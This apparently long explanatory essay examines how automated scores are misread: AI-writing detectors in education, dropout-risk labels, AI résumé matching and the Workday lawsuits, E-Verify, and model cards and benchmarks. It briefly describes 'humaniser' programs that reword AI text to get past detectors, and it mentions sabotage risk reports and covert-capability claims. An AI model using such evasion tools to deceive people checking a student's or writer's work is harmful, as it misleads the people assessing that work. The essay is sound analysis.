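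When the base rate is high, people can also be tempted to skip the individual evidence. In spring 2026, an economics professor at Brown University gave a take-home midterm, saw unusually high marks and moved the final exam to a supervised room. Among the 59 students who finished the course, the average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final. The professor concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, found almost no correlation (0.06) between students' marks on the two exams. If both exams measured the same ability, test anxiety or a harder final would not normally produce such a low correlation. Widespread cheating would, but so would a final that tested largely different material. Even if cheating was the cause, the marks can't identify which students cheated.

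### Turnitin's percentage

Many universities get their scores from Turnitin, which revised its model for English in October 2026. The software gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. It labels sentences above a threshold as AI and the rest as human. The percentage it reports is the share of sentences labeled AI.

A score of 100% doesn't mean that the text is certainly AI-written. An essay gets 100% whether its sentences all only just cross the threshold or are all unmistakably AI-written. The percentage also covers only qualifying text, which excludes lists, headings, tables, references and code, so a 40% score on a lab report might refer to 40% of a short discussion section. In a document of a few hundred words, the result tends to be all or nothing, so the software may mark a mixed text as entirely AI-generated.

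If the score is between 1% and 19%, the teacher sees an asterisk with no figure and no highlighted sentences. Scores in this range are less reliable, and Turnitin's *How to access the AI Writing Report* states that the company hides them "to reduce misinterpretation". A separate grey symbol marks submissions that the software couldn't process, for example because they had fewer than 300 words of prose. This is better than showing a zero for an essay that the software didn't check. Hiding low scores also makes the display change abruptly at 20%. If 19 of 100 sentences are flagged, the teacher sees only an asterisk, but one more flagged sentence changes the display to "20%" with 20 highlighted sentences.

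Turnitin aims to keep false positives below 1% of fully human documents and tests each update on more than 700,000 papers written before ChatGPT. To do this, the company accepts that it will miss some AI text, so a document that scores 50% could contain as much as 65% AI writing. Turnitin's list of detectable models ends with releases from March 2026 and omits newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.2. The software may still detect their text, but Turnitin doesn't guarantee it.

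The company also tells teachers not to act on the percentage alone. That advice is hard to follow partly because the percentage appears inside the Similarity Report, which teachers have long used to find plagiarism. A teacher can check a plagiarism match by opening the source and comparing the two texts. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) points out that an AI detector can't cite evidence of this kind. A blue highlight on a sentence shows only that the software flagged it as possibly AI-written. Students normally can't see the report unless an instructor shares a copy.

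### How accurate detectors are now

Recent tests show that the best detectors rarely flag human writing as AI. Much of the criticism of detectors rests on tests from 2023, when they were far worse. Desai and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents known to be human-written, and it flagged none. It caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Given the sample size, the actual false positive rate could still be up to about 0.03%. At that rate, even if AI wrote only 2% of essays, about 98% of flags would be right. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but other studies have had similar results.

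The research group Epoch AI tested three detectors in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established writers, all from before ChatGPT. It also tested them on AI passages, some written from a short prompt and others written to imitate a particular author after the AI had read five samples.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, basic prompt | AI passages missed, imitated style |
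|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction, so an English department that used it for creative writing could see a false positive rate of about 10%, well above the overall rate. But the human passages came from well-known authors, and first-year students may write quite differently.

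The best detectors now err mainly by missing AI-written text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. But it labelled between 27% (social sciences) and 45% (health sciences) of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human. The miss rate also depended heavily on which version of a language model rewrote the abstract. Passing the detector is therefore only weak evidence that an essay was written without AI.

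*Trusting AI to detect AI* describes a test of 13 detectors on more than 280,000 samples. The detectors performed acceptably on theses but failed systematically on short coursework and code. A university that chose a detector for its results on dissertations would therefore know little about how well it handles a 400-word weekly response.

Some teachers ask a chatbot, rather than a specialised tool, whether AI wrote an essay. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, calls this highly unreliable. That was true of older models, but tests by Desai and colleagues show that it no longer holds for the strongest ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human documents. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model that anyone can download, misjudged the prose of about 14% of the fully human documents in the smaller sample. A teacher's false positive rate could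 therefore depend on which chatbot the teacher uses.

### Edited writing

The hardest cases are texts that a person and a program wrote together. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using 642 published abstracts whose prose Gemini 3 Flash was asked to improve. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions of abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the untouched abstracts from 2013–15.

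Karr and colleagues treat the flags on AI-improved abstracts as a kind of false positive because the ideas were the human authors' own. That stretches the term, since the flags correctly indicated that AI had rewritten the text, following a prompt for better prose that sounded more human. The university, rather than the detector, makes the mistake when it punishes someone for a flag on editing that its own rules permit.

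The researchers also ran the AI-written abstracts through a "humaniser", a program that rewords text to get past detectors. Fewer than 4% were still flagged. A student who openly has AI tidy a draft could therefore be much more likely to face questions than one who has AI write everything and then pays for a humaniser. This is a serious problem for any policy built on flags, even if false positives on untouched human writing become very rare.

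The percentage can also mislead on work that mixes human and AI writing. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Study finds detectors struggle to accurately identify amount of AI content* that researcher Lucky E. Atamhenwan ran 81 essays through Turnitin, which flagged none of the fully human ones. But on mixed essays, it could overstate light AI use and understate heavy use. A department that sends cases above 50% to a panel and handles the rest with a warning could therefore treat a student who used less AI more harshly than one who used more.

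### Second-language and autistic writers

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, which Topaz and Bahl summarise. On average, the seven detectors tested wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers, but they made almost no errors on essays by American eighth graders. Many detectors at the time relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word. People writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which makes their text predictable, as AI text tends to be.

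This doesn't hold for every detector or language. Isley and colleagues found no sign that their detector made more mistakes on essays by international applicants. Hao, who works for the testing organisation ETS, cites two larger studies of ETS essays in which carefully built detectors weren't biased against non-native speakers. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) finds that non-native writers' essays in Czech are less predictable than native speakers', so the premise that non-native writing is more predictable doesn't hold there.

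*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) shows how much false positive rates depend on the tool. It tested 13 publicly available research detectors on 135,389 pairs of manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each pair consisting of a draft and its professionally edited version. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing cut one detector's rate from 17% to 8% but raised another's from 25% to 32%. None of these was a commercial tool that schools buy, so the extremes don't apply to Turnitin or Pangram. But the results show that "AI detectors are biased" is too broad a claim to help a school. A school needs the false positive rate for the current version of its own tool, on students like its own.

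The evidence on autistic writers is weaker. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. The gap was statistically significant, but the detector is obsolete, and the researchers couldn't confirm who was autistic or rule out AI use in the newer posts. Their result is a reason to test current detectors on autistic students' essays.

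### What schools and universities did with the scores

In September 2025, a teacher in Maryland sent 17-year-old Ailsa Ostovitz a screenshot from an AI detector showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment about the music she listens to. Ostovitz denied it and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher didn't reply and marked her down, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*.

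If the screenshot described the score correctly, there was a 69% chance that Ostovitz hadn't used AI. GPTZero's co-founder Edward Tian told NPR that a GPTZero score below 50% means the text is more likely human. NPR doesn't name the detector that the teacher used, so that detector's scores may work differently. After meeting Ostovitz's mother in November, the teacher no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI. Ostovitz now runs her homework through several detectors and rewrites any of her own sentences that they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment.

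The school district advises teachers not to rely on detectors and doesn't pay for one, but this teacher used one anyway. In a national poll cited by NPR, more than 40% of teachers of grades 6 to 12 had used a detector in the previous school year. John Grady, a teacher in Ohio, is more careful with his detector. When GPTZero gives a score above 50%, he checks the document's revision history to see how long the student spent writing. If that looks odd too, he asks the student about it. He estimates that about three-quarters of those who did use AI admit it.

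In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reported from internal documents that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. During that time, her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes kept her from getting a graduate job.

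ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But emails and documents Bergin obtained indicate staff regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. One paramedic student was accused because of an 84% score. When he asked for more evidence, the university sent him his own essay without the highlighting.

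The quarter of referrals that were dismissed isn't the detector's error rate, because a panel may dismiss a case against a student who did use AI, for lack of proof, and some referrals had nothing to do with AI. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Broadley said about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 didn't, so there could be at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches, or a fifth of all referrals. Either the internal total was too high, as the university maintains, or most cases ended in neither a confirmed breach nor a dismissal after investigation. Some of those cases could have been dismissed immediately.

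Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay after working on it with a tutor from a university support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI-writing score of 100%. Newby denied using AI to write it, and his parents ran it through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. The university found him responsible for misconduct, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. The dispute went to court as *Newby v. Adelphi*.

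In January 2026, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. The judge gave four reasons:

- The professor had sent Newby an email after the finding, encouraging him to contest it and to repeat that AI hadn't written the essay. This undermined the professor's own accusation.
- Adelphi didn't give Newby the chance to consult an adviser of his choice, which its code of conduct guaranteed.
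- The official who handled the case didn't consider the results from the other two detectors.
- The same official issued the finding and decided the appeal.

The court did not decide whether Turnitin's detector is accurate, whether AI wrote the essay, or whether a university may use such scores in a fair procedure. It faulted Adelphi for ignoring the two contrary results but did not rule that they were correct. Those results may not have been strong evidence, since a detector that misses most AI text gives a low score to almost everything. The judgment also relies on Adelphi's own rules, so it is less useful to students at universities whose rules promise fewer protections.

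Procedure has been the weak point in Britain as well. In July 2025, the ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales published four cases about alleged AI misconduct and wholly or partly upheld three of the complaints. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem) describes one student who told a panel that they had used Google to find synonyms, which the panel recorded as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. Another student, who is autistic, had work flagged twice, and the university eventually cleared both pieces. If both flags were false, the false alarms clustered on one student, a pattern that a single error rate does not show.

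Some universities have switched the indicator off. ACU (2025) did so from 17 March 2025, initially as a pilot, but kept Turnitin's plagiarism report. Aformeziem lists the University of Waterloo (September 2025) and Curtin University (January 2026), and reports that UCLA and UC San Diego did the same in 2024. The University of Melbourne still gives staff access, and notes in *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* that much of the debate about errors hasn't concerned Turnitin's detector.

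Switching a detector off stops its false alarms, but staff will still have suspicions. In the study by Isley and colleagues, the admissions office used no detector, yet applicants with AI-written essays were less likely to be admitted than similar applicants without them. The researchers also asked five admissions officers to judge a set of essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had classified about a third as human. These hunches are less accurate than a good detector, and they leave no score that a student could challenge.

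### Wisconsin's three colours

Schools also use flags to decide which pupils to help, and a false alarm might seem harmless there. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gives pupils in the middle grades a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of graduating from high school on time, based on information such as test scores, attendance and disciplinary records. It then reduces the score to low, moderate or high risk, shown in green, yellow or red.

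*False Alarm*, a 2023 investigation by Todd Feathers for the news outlet The Markup, reported that when the system predicted that a student wouldn't graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. The system was also wrong more often about Black and Hispanic students than about white students.

A prediction that is usually wrong can still be informative. About one in ten Wisconsin students doesn't graduate on time, so a flagged group in which more than one in four fail to do so is at well above average risk. Making three unnecessary offers of free tutoring for each useful one may be worthwhile, but the same error rate would be indefensible in a misconduct case.

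The colours make this hard to see. If the cut-off for red were 75 and the scores were calibrated, a student with a score of 74 would have about a three-in-four chance of graduating on time, but the teacher would see the same red as for a student with a score of 20. Someone who takes red to mean "will drop out" may expect less of a child who will probably graduate, so the label could do harm even though nobody meant it as a punishment.

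In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) later examined whether the system helped. Using nearly a decade of data, they found that it accurately ranked students by their risk of dropping out. To isolate the effect of the label, they compared students with scores just above and just below a cut-off, who were nearly identical except for their label. The higher-risk label may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

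They also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. Dropout risk in Wisconsin depends so heavily on a student's school and district that the state could target support about as efficiently using only that information. Extra money or staff could go to the schools with the highest risk, without a red label beside any child's name.

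## AI recommendations and automated flags in hiring

Employers also use software to score applicants, often before anyone has read their applications. The software may label one applicant a "strong" match and another "low". A recruiter can easily take "strong" as a prediction that the applicant would do the job well, when the software may only have compared a résumé with a job advertisement.

### What goes into a match score

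One common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Software computes one list for the job description (*j*) and one for each résumé (*r*), then ranks the résumés by cosine similarity:

similarity = (*j* · *r*) / (|*j*| |*r*|)

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a text is about nursing and one for how much it is about management. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, with no simple meaning. If the job is (3, 1) and a résumé is (6, 2), the similarity is 1, because the proportions are the same. A résumé of (1, 3) gets 0.6. An excellent nurse and a careless one with the same work history would both get 1.

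Details irrelevant to the job can also change the ranking. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had three language models rank résumés by similarity to job descriptions, varying the candidates' names and group memberships, such as a Black student union. When White and Black candidates competed for high-paid jobs, about 84% of the top-ranked résumés belonged to White candidates, compared with about 50% expected from an even-handed ranking.

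The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes Candidate Skills Match, a feature sold by the software company Workday. It extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". The last two labels are useful because they distinguish a missing result from a poor one. But if a recruiter opens only the "strong" and "good" applications, someone whose résumé the software couldn't read is no better off than someone with a "low" match.

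A score can also come from a model trained on past outcomes, and its meaning then depends on which outcomes were used. The Danish job portal Jobindex trained its recommender on whether candidates responded positively when a recruiter contacted them about a job (Kaya and Bogers, 2026, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*). A high score is therefore partly a sign that the candidate would welcome being contacted. Jobindex doesn't know which candidates employers go on to hire, so it can't check the scores against performance at work.

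One of the 22 recruiting professionals in the US interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between a résumé and a job description. Applicants also use chatbots to rewrite their résumés in the language of the advertisement, which can make a résumé match the job description more closely without changing what the applicant can do. As a result, some recruiters have become suspicious of near-perfect résumés, and one called signs of AI writing a "yellow flag".

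To turn a match score into a forecast, a developer would need records of how people with different scores performed once hired. Without those records, the positive predictive value of a "should be interviewed" mark is unknown. Even with them, nobody would know how the rejected applicants would have performed.

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) avoided that gap by measuring everyone's performance. In the UK, 1,191 people did a timed task of adding two-digit numbers and wrote short applications for a hypothetical job doing the same task. Human evaluators and GPT-4o scored the applications from 1 to 10. The scores correlated with actual performance under every method of evaluation, but the paper reports only that the correlations exceeded 0.144. A correlation of 0.144 accounts for about 2% of the variation in performance. Real résumés contain more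 evidence than a few sentences about motivation and strategy, so they may predict performance better, but an employer would have to test that.

Ignoring a recommendation isn't necessarily better than following it. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which hiring managers who overruled recommendations from an automated, non-AI system tended to hire less productive workers. A recruiter needs to know whether anyone has checked a score against job performance before deciding how much weight to give it.

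### How closely people follow biased advice

Many employers rely on a person to catch hiring software's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues tested this safeguard with 528 US adults, who completed 1,526 usable hiring scenarios for 16 jobs. Eight of the jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were White, and the other two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which someone chose him. Every remaining shortlist therefore had two candidates from one racial group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group had the majority.

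Each participant did one scenario without AI advice and three with simulated AI recommendations. One set of recommendations was balanced. Another was moderately biased, either favouring White candidates at the same rates as real language models had or reversing those rates. The severely biased set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates of how often participants chose a White majority.

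| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Choices made without advice didn't differ significantly from those made with balanced advice. When the advice was moderately biased, participants followed it almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the moderately biased recommendations favoured White candidates 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. Participants resisted severe bias a little, but still sided with the recommended group in at least 85% of cases.

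The 90% figure applies only to severe bias and high-status jobs. The researchers also chose the four qualified résumés to be about equally good, so a participant with no other reason to prefer one could reasonably use the recommendation as a tie-breaker. Participants might reject a recommendation for a clearly weaker candidate, but the experiment didn't test this because the simulated AI never recommended the unqualified one. Still, a real vacancy can attract dozens of similar applicants, and a tie-breaker that usually favours one race would be discriminatory.

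People who thought poorly of the AI's advice were not reliably protected from its influence. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as low quality were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than when they had no advice. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by only 4% on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted those stereotypes. Perhaps they recognised only the familiar bias. This explanation is tentative because this part of the analysis was exploratory and participants gave their opinions of the AI only after finishing the task.

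The researchers also had some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés and others take it afterwards. This test measures how quickly people pair words or pictures, in this case ones related to race and social status. Some employers use such tests in bias training. Taking the test before screening appeared to make choices about 13% less stereotypical. For example, participants were more willing to favour Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs.

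That is a weak basis for a training programme. The order of the tasks had a significant overall interaction with job status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The result also doesn't show that the test made people less inclined to follow the AI, because task order interacted with job status and not with the recommendations. People's test scores didn't help predict their choices either. If the effect is real, any reminder about stereotypes might work just as well.

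A simulation like this can isolate the effect of advice because the researchers control everything else. It can't measure how often employers' tools produce biased recommendations or how many applicants lose jobs because of them. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, all the candidates were men, and the résumés of non-White candidates stated their race through club memberships. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, whereas a recruiter may have to explain a bad shortlist to a manager.

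Interviews suggest that professionals can be just as deferential. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result. Another said she didn't need to double-check the applicants her office's AI tool filtered out. All the interviewees used generative AI in hiring, and the researchers found most of them by contacting 560 people, so the interviews can't show how common these habits are.

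### Recruiters and recommendations at Jobindex

Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers studied what recruiters there did over the 27 months ending in July 2025. For each vacancy, the software recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check the list before searching the database themselves, or go straight to searching. They usually contacted 15 to 25 people per job. The researchers excluded vacancies that several recruiters had handled, which left 58,765 to analyse.

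The study divided the rate at which recruiters contacted women whose CVs were online by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means the rates were equal, and 0.8 means that women's chance of being contacted was 80% of men's.

| Candidates | Women's contact rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, if recruiters had contacted them all | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
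| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 0.854 |
| Of these, found on the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who checked the list of recommendations made the most balanced selections, even though the list was the least balanced source. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together are "more than the sum of" their parts, and that looking at the recommendations first improves later searches.

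The figures do not establish that the software made selections more balanced, because recruiters chose when to use the list, partly according to the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. If they skipped it more often for jobs in male-dominated fields, their unaided selections would look less balanced even if the software had no effect. The field matters a lot, because the ratio ranged from 0.37 for candidates in telecommunications to 3.19 for those in hairdressing and personal care.

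Most of the apparent benefit of combining people and software could come from the mix of jobs. The software's lists offer a rough check, because it produced one for every job whether or not the recruiter looked at it. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies about 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. The two groups of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter acted, compared with a gap of 0.041 in the recruiters' selections. The paper's text gives the latter gap as 0.063, but that is the difference between unaided searches and searches made after checking the list.

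The comparison within the list is more convincing. Recruiters who checked the list contacted a more balanced set of people than its top recommendations, with a ratio of 0.791 compared with 0.710 for the same jobs, so they weren't just copying the ranking. But a more balanced selection isn't necessarily a better one, and the study had no data on who got hired. More balanced selections didn't receive fewer positive responses from candidates.

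Wilson's participants closely followed the recommendations they saw, but these recruiters departed from the software's ranking, probably in part because they had more alternatives. The recruiters could choose from 100 recommendations and then run their own searches, while Wilson's participants had to choose three people from five, with a recommendation beside some of them. The candidates in the Danish database also differed in experience, location and salary expectations, which gave recruiters reasons to disagree with the software. The researchers in Wilson's experiment had removed most such reasons.

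The size and visibility of the bias also differed. Jobindex hid names, photos and gender from its recruiters, and its software was only moderately less balanced than the recruiters were. Wilson's severe condition excluded an entire racial group. Neither study can confirm or refute the other's main finding, because one examined gender in Denmark and the other examined race in the US.

The two sets of results are compatible if people defer most when they can't easily tell candidates apart or search for other ones. An employer could then reduce deference by giving recruiters more time and a way to search beyond the recommended candidates. Neither study tested that directly, and neither had recruiters judge candidates before seeing the advice.

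### E-Verify's "tentative nonconfirmation"

E-Verify, a US government system, instead restricts what an employer may do with a flag. Employers use it after hiring someone to check whether that person is allowed to work in the country. It compares details from the person's employment form with Social Security and Homeland Security records. If they don't match, the employer receives a "tentative nonconfirmation", also called a mismatch. A mismatch may mean that the person is not authorised to work, but it can also occur because they changed their name after marrying or because someone mistyped a number.

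The term "tentative nonconfirmation" is unusually careful. "Nonconfirmation" means that the system couldn't confirm the person's status, which is a weaker claim than "unauthorised worker", and "tentative" means that the result may change. The programme's rules reinforce both points by requiring the employer to tell the worker privately and let them contest the result. A worker who contests it has eight federal working days to contact the relevant agency. While the case is open, the employer may not fire or suspend them, cut their pay or delay their training because of the mismatch.

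Westat, a research company that evaluated the programme for the government, reported in 2007 and 2009 that some employers broke the rules by failing to tell workers about a mismatch or by restricting their work while they contested it. Some employers evidently treated a tentative result as final, despite its careful name and the clear rules.

Such failures also make it harder to measure how often the flag is right. In 2010, the US Government Accountability Office reported that about 2.6% of new hires checked in fiscal year 2009 received a tentative nonconfirmation. About 0.3% of all those checked contested the result and were cleared, and about 2.3% received a final nonconfirmation. The government couldn't determine how many of those 2.3% were ineligible to work and how many were eligible but never contested the result, in some cases because their employer hadn't told them they could. The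 figures therefore don't show that roughly nine in ten mismatches were correct, since a false flag that an employer hides from a worker looks the same as a correct one. The error rate may have changed since 2009, but any system that counts uncontested flags as correct has the same weakness.

### Workday and whether a score is a decision

Job applicants usually have no such protection against a low match score, and may never learn that they received one. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants allege that Workday's AI features discriminate by race, age, sex and disability. Derek Mobley, the lead plaintiff, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him.

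Workday argued that it does not "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict" how likely applicants are to succeed in a role. If that is accurate, a recruiter who treats "strong" as a forecast has read too much into it. But the judge, Rita Lin, pointed to Workday's website, which advertised AI-driven "job recommendations". A company that promotes a signal as a recommendation should expect customers to use it as one.

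In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go forward provisionally on behalf of applicants over 40. The plaintiffs argue that the software takes part in hiring decisions, and Lin held that it can do so without automatically rejecting anyone. She reasoned that if its recommendations put older applicants at a disadvantage, those applicants had to compete on unequal terms, however much weight each employer gave the scores. On this view, a score can do harm even if a person makes the final choice. Wilson's experiment supports that view, but Lin decided only that the allegations were sufficient to notify other applicants. She has not ruled on whether the software discriminates.

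Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state. The plaintiffs are also seeking to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin not to allow this, and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that a hearing on both of Workday's requests is due on 9 March 2027.

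Workday now argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of those 15,000 people. Each customer chooses whether to switch the features on. According to Workday, the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a reasonable objection to assuming that an algorithm caused every rejection, but it is weak evidence that the scores had no effect. Most applications fail anyway, so the relevant test is whether they failed more often where the features were on. Applicants can't easily supply that evidence, since they can't normally tell from a rejection email whether they were scored.

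Workday also points out that two different companies built the three disputed features, using different data. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, notes that one opinion in the case names four tools but mostly refers to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. The missing definition is a weakness because evidence of bias in a tool that compares skills wouldn't establish bias in one that finds past applicants for recruiters to contact, even if the same company sells both.

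### Eightfold and the right to dispute a score

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI* raises the separate question of whether a company that scores applicants is producing a report about them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law best known for covering credit checks, also covers background reports used in hiring. An employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining such a report, and must give them a copy and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of it. The applicant can then dispute errors with the company that compiled the report.

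The plaintiffs want the same duties to apply to AI scores. In October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) listed the case among those still testing how existing law applies to AI hiring tools.

A win for the plaintiffs would address the problem Workday's applicants face in proving that a score existed. It would also let people correct the information behind a score, such as a job the software missed or a qualification it assigned to the wrong person. Disputing the score itself would be harder. An applicant can show that she has a nursing licence, but it is less clear how she could show that a "fair" match should have been "good" unless the company also disclosed how it calculated the match.

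The right to dispute a report also gives less protection than E-Verify's rules do. Under the credit-reporting law, an employer must allow a reasonable time between sending the report and rejecting the applicant, but it doesn't have to keep the job open until the dispute is over. An applicant could get her score corrected after someone else has started the job.

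## Model cards and safety labels: what a summary of tests supports

An employer comparing two résumé scorers, or a university comparing two AI detectors, often has little information beyond what the developers publish about their own tests. Developers publish this in model cards, in longer documents called system cards and risk reports, and in very short ratings such as "80%" or "low risk". Each summarises tests of particular models under particular conditions, but readers tend to want to know about something slightly different, such as the next version of the model or a task that nobody tested.

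### From model cards to risk reports

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), a card was meant to be a page or two long, and the proposal included two worked examples, one for a program that detects smiles and one for a program that scores toxic comments. Of a card's nine sections, those on intended use (including out-of-scope uses), results by group, and caveats matter most for preventing overinterpretation.

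Results by group should include combinations of groups. Suppose a smile detector is tested on 1,000 photos, including 500 of women, 100 of whom are older women. It classifies 60% of the photos of older women correctly and 96% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 92.4%, and its accuracy for women is 88.8%. A care home for women could not tell from either figure that the detector fails on two in five of its residents.

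Today's documents are much longer and cover different topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log and sections on the company's internal use of the models, their biological and cyber capabilities, safeguards and threat models. A system card describes a product, including the filters around the model, so a reassuring result may depend on a filter that another company's product lacks.

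Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several models and argues for its ratings through a chain of numbered claims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Readers can look up a number in a model card, but they have to follow the report's argument to find out why a risk is rated "low".

### Blank sections and skipped ones

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. As a result, the sections readers most needed to judge a model's limits were often blank.

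*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) more recently reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and about 20% covered interpretability, which concerns how the model arrives at its outputs. These 100 cards were chosen for variety, so they are hard to compare with the earlier tens of thousands, which presumably include many hobby projects. The higher figures therefore aren't good evidence that cards have improved. They also don't show whether each section is useful. For example, "Do not use for illegal purposes" counts as covering out-of-scope uses, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to use the model.

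There is very little evidence on how people read model cards. The 2024 study added detailed cards to 42 models and found a moderate increase in downloads. This suggests that a card makes a model more attractive, but a card that hid every weakness might have the same effect. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs. For example, a rejected job applicant is unlikely to look for the model's card.

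Even expert readers skip a lot. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger who regularly reviews system cards says he did his best to skip the many things that have to be included "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as expected. That is a sensible way to find news, but you can easily miss a limit that has been in every edition and matters for your project. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) offers a summary for anyone without time to read all 186 pages, and I suspect most people who know the ratings learned them from summaries like it.

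### What a benchmark score leaves out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. An AI agent receives a bug report from an open-source project and changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. If a developer advertises a score of 80%, a reader needs at least five more facts to interpret it.

A benchmark score depends on the version of the test. The original SWE-bench is larger than SWE-bench Verified and includes badly specified problems, so a model's scores on the two aren't interchangeable, even though people often call both "SWE-bench".

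Test results also depend on the prompts and tools used with the model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, discussed this finding in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR thought a much more expensive setup, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts, could plausibly get the model to do hour-long software tasks reliably.

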